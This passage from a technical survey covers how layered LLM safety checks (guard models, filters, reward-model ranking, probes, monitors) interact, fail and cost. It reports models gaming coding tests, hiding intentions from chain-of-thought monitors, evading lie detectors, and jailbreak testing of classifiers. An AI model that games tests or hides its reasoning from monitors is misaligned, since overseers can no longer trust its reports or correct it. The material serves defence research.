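Neither model refused any harmless XSTest prompts without the added checks. The larger stacks stopped more attacks than the pair but caused at least six times as many false refusals. This part of the study did not test the checks separately, so it does not show whether each stack beat its best single check on the newer models.

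### Adding caution or telling requests apart

Guard models and filters don't change the generating model's judgement. Other defences change how readily it refuses, and combining those can have a different effect from combining guard models and filters. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 defences of this second type, 13 single and 15 combined, on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images as well as text.

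The researchers found that the defences had two main effects. Safety reminders, example refusals and further safety training made the model more likely to refuse every kind of request. Having the model first describe the image or state the user's intention tended to help it separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers call a combination of defences with the same effect "inter-mechanism" and a combination of defences with different effects "intra-mechanism", the reverse of the prefixes' usual meanings.

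The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on two test sets. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests answered.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench | MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 98 | 14 / 97 |
| Examples in the prompt | 15 / 97 | 37 / 95 |
| Safety training | 20 / 95 | 50 / 88 |
| Examples and safety training | 60 / 90 | 65 / 77 |
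| SafeDecoding | 8 / 97 | 31 / 94 |
| Examples and SafeDecoding | 38 / 96 | 55 / 87 |
| Safety reminder | 12 / 96 | 32 / 96 |
| Stating the intention first | 7 / 98 | 20 / 99 |
| Reminder and stating the intention | 36 / 97 | 51 / 86 |

Combining examples with safety training had a larger effect than independent vetoes would. If one defence refuses 15% of harmful requests and the other 20%, a veto stack with independent refusals would refuse 32%. The combination refused 60% on MM-SafetyBench, probably because both defences push the same model towards refusing, so together they can make it refuse requests it would answer under either one alone. This would also explain why the combination answered only 77% of the requests in MOSSBench, which are harmless but look suspicious.

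Long and colleagues conclude that combining the two effects gives a better balance, but their results only partly support this. On MM-SafetyBench, adding the intention step to a safety reminder tripled refusals of harmful requests without reducing answers to harmless ones. But on MOSSBench, safety training alone did about as well as that pair. By their summary score, the average of the two percentages, examples with safety training beat every cross-effect combination on both test sets.

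The advantage over a single defence also depended on the test and the size of the model. With the 13-billion-parameter version on MM-SafetyBench, the best combination had an average score of 74%, against 60% for the best single defence. On MOSSBench, both reached 72%. Adding examples to the prompt alone achieved that score, with the model refusing 52% of harmful requests and answering 92% of harmless ones.

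These scores measure refusal more directly than harm. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I am sorry", so an apology followed by dangerous instructions would have counted as a success for the defence.

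## How one check changes what the next one receives

The formulas for joint miss rates assume that two checks evaluate the same text and that neither alters it. But in a stack, a filter determines which drafts a reward model can rank, and the developer may have trained the generating model on the filter's outputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused harmless prompts that no single check had refused. Interactions between checks can also let more harm through.

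### Filtering drafts, then ranking them

A common design draws N drafts, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining draft with the highest reward model score. If the filter rejects every draft, the system gives no answer. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study what happens when both the filter and the reward model make mistakes. They call it safety hacking whenever the returned draft passes the filter but is unsafe.

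Suppose that 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe draft. The system will return an unsafe draft whenever at least one of these appears. The chance that none appears in N draws is 0.99ᴺ, so the chance of an unsafe answer is at least

1 − 0.99ᴺ

The chance that an unsafe draft wins is at least 1% for one draft, 15% for 16, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. It may be higher because an unsafe draft with a lower score can also win if no safe draft is available. The arithmetic is the same as for over-optimisation in ordinary best-of-N, but here every draft has already passed a safety check, so a developer might assume that ranking them by helpfulness is harmless.

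A more accurate filter only delays the problem. If such drafts make up 0.1% of draws instead of 1%, the chance of an unsafe answer reaches 95% after about 3,000 draws. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how small the average errors of the filter and the reward model are.

Usually some safe drafts also score highly. For any score t, let a be the share of draws that are safe, pass the filter and score above t, and let b be the share that are unsafe, pass and score above t. The system must return an unsafe draft if at least one unsafe draft scores above t and no safe one does. Therefore

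P(unsafe answer) ≥ (1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ

With a = 0.1%, b = 1% and 100 drafts, the chance is at least 57%.

As N grows, the winning score rises, so the result depends more and more on the highest-scoring safe and unsafe drafts. If unsafe drafts have the heavier upper tail, meaning that they increasingly outnumber safe drafts at very high scores, the chance of an unsafe answer can approach 100%. This happens exactly when, for some choice of t that may change with N, the expected number of safe drafts scoring above t (N × a) shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones (N × b) grows without limit.

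A simulation shows how much the reward model's extreme errors matter. Of the simulated drafts, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The unsafe drafts were worth less on average, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as spread out. The share of unsafe answers rose from 2.3% with one draft to 99.96% with 8,192. When the researchers made the errors equally spread out for safe and unsafe drafts, the share fell to zero by 32 drafts.

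### The same test with language models

The researchers then drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 714 harmful prompts. They tried two filters, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and two reward models, Beaver and Skywork. A separate classifier, trained for HarmBench, judged which responses were unsafe. The table shows the share of returned answers that were unsafe. The last two columns break down the share for 256 responses by cause.

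| Filter and reward model | 1 draft | 256 drafts | Only unsafe drafts passed | Unsafe draft outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

Drawing more drafts made it much less common for all the drafts that passed the filter to be unsafe. When the Beaver reward model ranked the drafts, its errors more than cancelled this benefit, and the result was less safe than a single draft would have been. With Skywork as the reward model, the same drafts and filter gave a safer result than a single draft.

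Beaver is the helpfulness model from the Safe RLHF project, which scores harm separately. This may explain why Beaver favoured unsafe drafts, and it means that ranking with Beaver doesn't protect against unsafe drafts the filter misses.

The increase with Beaver is far smaller than in the simulation, and most systems would draw fewer than 256 drafts. The percentages also exclude prompts for which no draft passed. With ShieldGemma, the share of such prompts fell from 14.2% with one draft to 1.3% with 256. Returning no answer is acceptable when the request is harmful, and extra drafts make that outcome less likely.

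### What gentler selection can repair

Wachi and colleagues also tested a less selective ranker. It picks at random from the drafts that pass, giving each one the weight

w = max(0, (r − λ) / β)

Here r is the reward score, limited to a fixed range, and λ is the value that makes the weights average 1. A large β gives the drafts nearly equal chances, while a small β makes the method behave like best-of-N.

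If κ is the share of passing drafts that are unsafe and C is the average of w², then

|P(unsafe answer) − κ| ≤ √[(C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)]

With equal weights, C is 1 and the chance of an unsafe answer is exactly κ. If κ is 5% and C is 1.1, the chance is at most 12%. C cannot exceed 1 plus the range of the scores divided by β, however many drafts the system draws. But choosing the best of N passing drafts gives C = N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2, so the formula soon stops giving a useful limit as N grows.

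In the simulation with 8,192 drafts, this method returned an unsafe answer 1.5% of the time at β = 1 and 15.2% at β = 0.02. However, gentler selection cannot identify the unsafe drafts that passed the filter, and it loses some of the benefit of a good ranker. With Skywork and 256 drafts, gentler selection returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top score. A developer who doesn't know whether the reward model favours unsafe drafts can use gentler selection to limit the risk, but a better filter or reward model would address the cause.

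The proofs cover independent drafts that pass through the filter once, but not self-critique or stepwise steering, where earlier scores influence later text. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such feedback could amplify a filter's errors more, but did not test this.

### Training a generator for its filter

A filter can also change the drafts it receives if the developer trains the generating model to avoid being blocked. Suppose the filter blocks any response with an estimated probability of harm, t, of at least 0.5. If the training reward depends only on whether the filter blocks, a response with t = 0.49 gets the same reward as one with t = 0.01, so training can leave many responses just below the threshold. If the estimates are accurate, the filter is wrong about half the time on those responses, compared with 5% of the time at t = 0.05 or t = 0.95.

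Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose a method called Boundary Guidance that trains the model to stay away from the threshold. They first prove that the system as a whole does worst at the threshold, provided that showing a response becomes less valuable as t rises, blocking it becomes no less valuable, and the threshold is where the two values are equal. Their reward is

R = u + |t − 0.5|

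where u is a reward model's score for the response. The second term adds 0.48 for a response with t = 0.02 and also for one with t = 0.98. Unmistakably harmful text earns the bonus because the filter should block it. The method therefore relies on the filter remaining in place, and a model trained this way could be more dangerous without it.

The tests used three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Gemma 2 model, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. The training set had 7,880 prompts, about half of them adversarial and most of the rest harmless. GPT-4.1 scored the combined system for harmfulness from 0 to 3 and for helpfulness from 1 to 4. Blocked responses received a 0 for harmfulness and a 1 for helpfulness. Each cell in the table gives harmfulness, then helpfulness.

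| Model | Before training | Full reward | Filter term only | Reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 / 2.13 | 0.17 / 2.26 | 0.01 / 1.40 | 0.15 / 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 / 2.72 | 0.04 / 2.75 | 0.03 / 2.75 | 0.03 / 2.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 / 2.63 | 0.04 / 2.66 | 0.01 / 2.67 | 0.11 / 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 / 2.77 | 0.03 / 2.71 | 0.05 / 2.80 | 0.05 / 2.79 |

With the full reward, harmfulness fell for all four models and helpfulness stayed about the same or rose. The training also moved scores away from the threshold, as intended. On adversarial prompts, the share of the smallest model's responses with t below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 80% to 97%.

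When the reward contained only the filter term, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. Its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24, where 1 means an outright refusal or a useless answer. A refusal earns nearly the full bonus because the filter rates it as very likely to be safe, and without u nothing in the reward favours a useful answer. The larger models did not collapse this way with Llama Guard 2, but Qwen2.5-7B's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 when the researchers trained it with a smaller filter, ShieldGemma-2B.

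The last column of the table weakens the case for Boundary Guidance. Training on the reward model alone produced most of the same gains. Adding the filter term clearly reduced harm only for Gemma, and it made the smallest model slightly less safe and less helpful. The tests also did not include a model trained simply to avoid being blocked, so they do not measure how much that common practice harms a system. Each result comes from one training run. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also rated the models trained on the filter term alone as less harmful, but it rated all of them except the largest as less helpful than before.

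Another version shows the danger of relying on the next check to catch a problem. On prompts that a classifier labeled unsafe, Ball and Haupt rewarded the model for responses that the filter would rate as more harmful, so that the filter could block them more easily. For Qwen2.5-14B, blocked responses rose from 33 to 305. But harmfulness nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.27, because the model wrote more explicit harmful text and the filter did not catch all of it.

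Pushing scores to the extremes also helps only if the extreme scores are correct. Boundary Guidance gives the full bonus to harmful responses that the filter confidently passes, like those that Lee and colleagues found with Jev. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could make a model produce more of these responses.

### When a check becomes a training signal

Boundary Guidance uses the same filter to train the model and to screen its responses. This kind of reuse makes the filter's later verdicts less informative, even if the training works.

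Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of tasks and a check catches 90% of those cases. Suppose also that training on the check's verdicts removes 95% of the misbehaviour it catches and none of what it misses. Misbehaviour then falls from 10% of tasks to 1.45%. But the cases the check misses still make up 1% of tasks, so its miss rate rises from 10% to 69%. A developer who assumed the miss rate was still 10% would expect misbehaviour to get past the check on 0.145% of tasks, about a seventh of the true figure.

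Unlike the model in this example, the one described in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) learned to hide its intentions. The researchers were training it to write code that passed a set of tests, and it sometimes cheated by changing or skipping the tests. GPT-4o, acting as a monitor, caught far more of this cheating when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, because at first the model often stated its plan openly.

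The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. OpenAI recommends against strong training pressure on written reasoning. If the reasoning is unfit for users to read, a separate model can summarise it for them.

That advice reflects how useful the reasoning is as evidence. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

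Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not fully protect it from being distorted by training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model rewarded only for its outputs can still learn to write misleadingly safe reasoning. Learning to produce safe-looking outputs can carry over to the reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper introduces two changes to training that kept the reasoning easier to monitor and improved task performance.

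Developers can also train on the reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes several such incidents. Redwood warns that misleading reasoning could make intentional misbehaviour look accidental, and that later models could inherit the problem if developers start training them on the affected reasoning. It notes that Anthropic's risk report did not depend much on monitoring the reasoning.

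### Can training on one check damage another?

A developer might train a model on one check and keep another out of training to use later as independent evidence. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether the second check still works after such training. They had Gemma 3 1B write five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then trained it to prefer the response that a check scored as least toxic. The check was a text classifier in one version, a single probe in another, and the average of ten probes in a third.

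The table shows how well other probes could still detect toxicity after training. The measure is AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Check used for training | Toxic responses | AUC of probes kept out of training | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
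| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of responses were toxic. Training on the text classifier damaged the probes more than training on a probe did, although the classifier never used the model's activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing responses by probe score encourages the model to keep the features that probes detect. They ran each version only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between toxicity rates of 11% and 15% could be chance.

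The result is still a useful warning that neither keeping a check out of training nor using a different kind of check guarantees it will stay accurate. Training new probes afterwards restored high accuracy in the researchers' other experiments, but not when the model had been trained on the text classifier.

### When training on a check is acceptable

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues against a general ban on training against monitors, because all safety training rewards some measurable substitute for good behaviour, such as a human rating, a reward model's score or a monitor's verdict. It therefore discusses which checks developers should use for training and which they should save for evaluation.

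Part of the essay's case is that the OpenAI experiment made it unusually easy for the model to hide its cheating. During training with penalties, the monitor read the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could avoid the penalty by leaving its plan out of the reasoning and still cheat in its code. If the monitor had also examined the code, an honest solution might have been easier to learn than a hidden cheat.

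Several experiments that the essay cites fit this explanation. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide flaws in code from monitors. When the training used a monitor of either the output or the reasoning, the model learned to use its reasoning to evade that monitor. When the training used both monitors at once, the model could not use reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the reasoning monitor.

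The strength of the check also matters. In experiments by FAR, an AI safety research group, a model trained with a lie detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught more than about 80%, the model lied less than 25% of the time. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour during training also favoured honesty. These thresholds come from one dataset and may not apply to other checks, but they suggest that a weak check is a particularly bad training signal.

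The essay also repeats a calculation by Matt MacDermott that compares training on a test with using the test to reject bad models. Suppose only 10% of training methods produce a well-behaved model, and a test passes 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of the others. If a developer tries methods at random and discards every model that fails, half of the remaining models will be well behaved, because 9% of all models are well behaved and pass, and another 9% pass without being well behaved. If the developer instead trains on the test, and models can easily learn to pass it without behaving better, every model passes and only 10% are well behaved.

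The test keeps its value if developers use it only to reject models. A second independent test of the same quality would raise the share from 50% to 90%. In practice, developers learn from failed tests and adjust the next training run, so even a test used only for rejection can slowly become a training signal.

The essay suggests that a developer who finds misbehaviour could, instead of penalising it, fix the flaw in the task that made cheating possible, discard the affected examples, or train the model on a written principle that covers the whole class of misbehaviour. It also quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who is more concerned about repeatedly retraining a probe as the model trains than about using a fixed one. Repeated retraining could teach the model to represent misbehaviour in ways that no probe can easily detect.

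### The order of the checks

None of these studies compared the same checks in different orders, but their results and some simple arithmetic favour certain arrangements.

Self-critique should come before ranking, as in AURA, because it can supply safe drafts for the reward model to choose. A blocking check should come after the last step that writes, changes or selects text. If a guard model approves a draft and self-critique then revises it, the user receives text the guard model has not checked, and revision sometimes makes a harmless draft harmful.

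Ranking before filtering limits safety hacking. The reward model picks one draft, and the filter checks only that draft. If it passes, the usual order, filtering first, would return the same draft. If it fails, ranking first returns no answer, whereas filtering first returns the best draft that passed, which may also be unsafe.

The table uses the earlier example, in which 1% of drafts are unsafe and pass the filter. It also assumes that another 9% are unsafe and fail the filter, and that all safe drafts pass. Finally, it assumes that the reward model scores every unsafe draft above every safe one and ranks the unsafe drafts in random order.

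| Drafts | Filter first: unsafe answer | Rank first: unsafe answer | Rank first: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 3.4% | 31% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 73% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% | 90% |

When ranking comes before filtering, the chance of an unsafe answer never exceeds 10%, the filter's miss rate on unsafe drafts. With four drafts, the order hardly matters. In a real system, the limit would be the filter's miss rate on the unsafe drafts that the reward model prefers, which could be higher than its average miss rate.

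Ranking first causes more false refusals. If the filter wrongly rejects 2% of harmless drafts, ranking first leaves about 2% of harmless requests unanswered. Filtering four drafts first would leave almost none unanswered if the errors were independent. A compromise is to filter, rank, and then run a different filter on the winner. In the 100-draft example, an independent second filter that missed 10% of unsafe drafts would reduce unsafe answers from 63% to about 6%. A second filter similar to the first would help less, because both would tend to miss the same drafts.

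Retrying after a rejection weakens a final filter. Suppose an adversarial prompt makes every draft harmful and the filter has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. A system that makes a single attempt returns harmful text 10% of the time, but one that tries up to five times returns it 41% of the time. Giving a fixed refusal after one or two rejections limits this effect, but it also means refusing more harmless requests.

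If the developer trains the model on a filter's verdicts, a different check should make the final decision. The developer still has to remeasure that check's miss rate on responses from the newly trained model, since the earlier figure may no longer apply.

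## Cost and delay

The number and order of the checks also determine how much computation a stack uses and how long the user waits. More computation doesn't always mean a longer wait. Writing four drafts at the same time uses four times the computation of writing one but takes little longer. A critique adds to the wait because it can't begin until there is a draft to criticise.

### What each check adds

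A language model with P parameters performs roughly 2P arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes. Cunningham and colleagues use this approximation, which leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text, to compare a guard model with a probe. A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. A linear probe needs only one multiplication and one addition per activation, so a probe covering 46 layers with 4,096 activations each needs about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 21,000 times fewer.

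| Check | Extra work for one answer |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N − 1 more drafts, and N readings by the reward model |
| Self-critique | Reading the draft, writing a critique, reading both and writing a new version |
| Decoding control by token | A value or reward estimate for every candidate token |
| Decoding control by block | A guard call for every block, and any text that the model has to rewrite |
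| Guard model | One reading of the prompt, the response or both |
| Probe | Almost none |

A method such as ARGS that scores ten candidates for each token makes 5,000 reward estimates for a 500-token answer.

A guard model that checks a growing answer may also read the same text many times. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, write the cost of a check that runs at several points t as

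cost = κ_in · Σₜ (tokens read at t) + κ_out · S · Σₜ (tokens written at t)

where κ_in and κ_out are the prices of reading and writing a token, and S is the number of verdicts that the system averages into one score. Suppose a guard model checks a 500-token answer to a 500-token prompt after every 20 tokens. If it starts from the beginning each time, its 25 checks read 19,000 tokens. A single check at the end reads 1,000. The reading cost grows with the square of the answer's length, so an answer twice as long needs nearly four times as much rereading of its own text. A system can avoid this by storing the guard model's internal state between checks, and Cunningham and colleagues rely on such caching for the classifiers that follow a response as the model writes it.

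### One answer under three stacks

Reading a token adds less delay than writing one, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but has to write new tokens one after another. Writing also costs more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written.

The table applies those prices to a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer. It also assumes that the model writes 80 tokens a second, a critique takes 200 tokens, and the guard model and reward model each cost $0.80 per million tokens read. The waits leave out the time the models take to read their input, which is usually short, and assume that the four drafts or revisions run in parallel.

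| Stack | Price | First words appear | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.4 cents | Almost at once | 6.3 seconds |
| Probe, with a guard model reading 5.5% of exchanges | 2.4 cents | Almost at once | 6.3 seconds |
| Best-of-four, then a guard model | 10.0 cents | 6.3 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| Draft and critique, best of four revisions, then a guard model | 16.2 cents | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |

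The probe and occasional guard call add about 0.2% to the price. Best-of-four multiplies the price by 4.2. Nearly all of that increase comes from the extra drafts, since the reward model and guard model together cost only 0.4 cents. The total time is about the same as for the model alone, but the user sees nothing until the system has chosen a draft. In practice the wait would be slightly longer, because the system can't choose until the longest of the four drafts is finished. If the hardware could write only one draft at a time, the user would wait 25 seconds.

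A critique with a single revision and a final guard check would cost 7.0 cents, less than best-of-four, but would still take 15 seconds. Its steps have to run in sequence, so more hardware wouldn't shorten the delay much.

A developer could reserve the most expensive stack for suspicious requests. If a probe sent 5% of requests to it, the average price would be 3.1 cents. The other 95% would get no protection beyond the probe and the model's own training.

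### Checking while the model writes

A check that needs the whole answer makes the user wait until the model has finished writing it. Streaming guards, which check text as the model produces it, can release the beginning much sooner. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks short chunks of roughly a sentence each. It holds back each chunk until the guard model approves it, while the generating model writes the next one. If the guard model flags a chunk, the user has seen neither that chunk nor the one after it. CARE's 40-token buffer creates a similar wait, but SentGuard's chunks average only about 10 tokens.

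The researchers estimated the delay by replaying responses with an average of 160 tokens in 16 chunks. One guard call took 36 milliseconds on average, so a single check at the end added 36 milliseconds, and pausing the model for a check after every chunk added 16 × 36, or 576 milliseconds. When the checks ran while the model kept writing, they added 36 milliseconds in total at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second. Even at 160 tokens a second, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a 10-token chunk, so each check finishes before the next chunk does, and only the last check adds delay.

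At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes about 31 milliseconds to write. Each check then finishes about 5 milliseconds late, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. The simulation used the average duration for every guard call. On a busy server, some calls would take much longer and could delay the text even if the average stayed the same.

Running the checks in parallel hides the delay but doesn't reduce the computation. SentGuard still makes 16 guard calls for an average response, compared with one for a check at the end. It saves some computation by stopping unsafe responses early, on average 64 to 451 tokens before they would have ended, depending on the test set. But unsafe responses are rare in ordinary use, and if one in 10,000 is unsafe, even the largest saving averages less than 0.05 tokens per response.

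Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard averaged 69.6% and 9.3% on the same sets. The two-sentence window starts at the beginning of the response, not at the first harmful sentence. The guard model also reads the prompt, so some early catches may be reactions to the request rather than to the response.

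A false alarm rate of 7.41% would be far too high for ordinary traffic, though the test sets contain many sensitive conversations and are not a sample of ordinary traffic. Checking every chunk raises the rate because small chances of a false alarm add up over a response. The same happens when a process reward model scores every reasoning step.

Making the guard model larger had little effect on early detection. On the researchers' own test set, a version with 3 billion parameters caught 89.75% of unsafe responses within two sentences, and one with 30 billion caught 89.56%. Training on partial responses had a larger effect, raising the two-sentence detection rate on WildGuardTest, a separate test set, from 61.3% to 88.7%.

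### What a cascade costs

If the screening check in a cascade costs c₁ and sends a share e of exchanges to a second check that costs c₂, the average cost per exchange is

c₁ + e·c₂

Suppose the screening check uses a third as much computation as the second check and escalates 10% of exchanges. If c₂ is 1, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 per exchange. This is 43% of the computation needed to run the second check on every exchange. The screening check accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the cascade's total.

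Halving the escalation rate would reduce the total only from 0.433 to 0.383, and eliminating escalation would still leave the 0.333 from the screening check. Replacing that check with a probe removes nearly all of the 0.333, so the total falls to about 0.1 with the escalation rate unchanged.

The average hides differences between users. An escalated exchange uses c₁ + c₂ in compute, here 1.33, which is more than the second check alone. It may also take longer, so users who often ask about chemistry or computer security will face more of the delay, even if the system clears all their requests.

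### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tried each of these designs. Its Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules. The first generation added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the protected model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions. The first uses a pair of classifiers, and the second uses a single classifier for whole exchanges. Reading both sides together makes it harder to hide harm by splitting it between prompt and response, but it took a larger model to read the responses. The third version adds a smaller classifier in front, and the fourth replaces that smaller classifier with a probe. The table gives computation relative to the original pair.

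| System | Model it guarded | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 test queries | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

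The two-stage cascade has the same proportions as the worked example and used 5.4 times less computation than the single classifier. However, a newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier accounted for a factor of three, so the cascade itself contributed less than a factor of two.

The probe's contribution is easier to isolate, because both cascades use a second-stage classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. With c₁ close to zero, the formula gives 0.055, which is 7.9 times lower than the earlier cascade's 0.433. The measured figures, 27.8 for the earlier cascade and 3.5 for the probe, give the same ratio.

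Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4. That agrees with the other figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The percentage depends on the size of the protected model, so the same classifier would add about 5% to a model that needed one-fifth as much computation.

The final system refused 14 more requests per 100,000 than the two-stage version. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original classifiers, based on a fall from 0.38% in the original study to 0.05%. Compared with the version of the older system in the table, the drop is 32%. Even this comparison is approximate, because the figures come from different models and traffic.

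To test security, Anthropic invited people to find a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that got answers to all eight questions.

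The results support the conclusion that computation fell about eightfold without a measurable loss of security, but they do not show that the final system was more secure than the two-stage cascade. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the cascade. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce one vulnerability or none about half the time. The researchers had also changed the payments and questions between rounds of testing. Experts working outside the payment programme found methods that worked against the two-stage cascade on all the questions, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

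### Why a probe and a classifier complement each other

When the probe escalates an exchange, the final system weights its score and the classifier's almost equally:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a raw score, or logit. Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −1, or 27%. The combined logit is 0.65, or 66%. A high score from the probe can therefore lead to a block even if the classifier's score is low, and a low enough score from the classifier can clear an exchange that the probe flagged.

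Cunningham and colleagues tested such combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of a collection of public chatbot conversations. The probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped substantially more attacks than either alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with the smaller classifier instead used more computation and brought only a modest gain.

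Averaging two scores helps most when their errors are different. If the errors have equal variance and correlation r, averaging multiplies that variance by (1 + r)/2. This removes only 5% of the variance when r = 0.9, but 25% when r = 0.5. The researchers found that the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two classifiers did, which fits this explanation.

The likely reason is that the classifiers and the probe use different evidence. Both classifiers are language models that read the text of the exchange, while the probe reads activations inside the answering model. Anthropic argues that attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. All three checks were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference can't come from the examples alone.

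The rank correlation covers all the recorded attacks and doesn't measure how often two checks miss the same one. The researchers also chose the weights for each pair using the test data, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which is a reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

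### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a similar design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), training probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Checking every prompt with a comparably capable language model could double the cost of running the service. The probes were more than 10,000 times cheaper.

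Their cascade has two thresholds. The system passes prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold and treats those above the upper one as attacks. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model. This can save computation on obvious attacks as well as obviously harmless prompts, but the language model can no longer correct the probe's most confident false alarms.

The researchers measured performance with a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error rate of 2.04%, and the selected probe had 2.64%. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash did better than either. Another setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, which implies, by the cascade formula, that it sent around 2% of prompts to Flash. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the saving is much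 more certain than the gain in accuracy.

A more expensive second check did not help. Gemini 2.5 Pro had slightly higher error than Flash, and cascades with Flash did better at every cost.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks placed in very long computer code, because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. The selected probe, which uses the highest weighted average from windows of ten tokens, missed 3%. Training a probe directly on long prompts was also effective but made training 22 times as expensive.

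The selected probe was weaker on disguised requests. It missed 42% of prompts in which another model had hidden an attack inside a story, whereas Flash missed 21%. A cascade recovers only the missed prompts whose probe scores are high enough to trigger escalation. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The probes also examine only prompts, so they can't catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking request. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

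### Paying a monitor to reason

A guard model that writes out its reasoning uses far more computation than one that returns only a label. Pramod and colleagues measured how much the reasoning helps by testing four prompts for the monitor, each with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 records of AI agents at work, including some where the user has split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and others where malicious instructions are hidden in an email or a web page.

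On the split-up tasks, step-by-step reasoning made Gemma 4 write 49 to 80 times as many tokens and raised its AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as many tokens, and its AUC fell with every prompt, by 0.004 to 0.024. For one prompt, Qwen3.6's output rose from 156 to 17,577 tokens per record.

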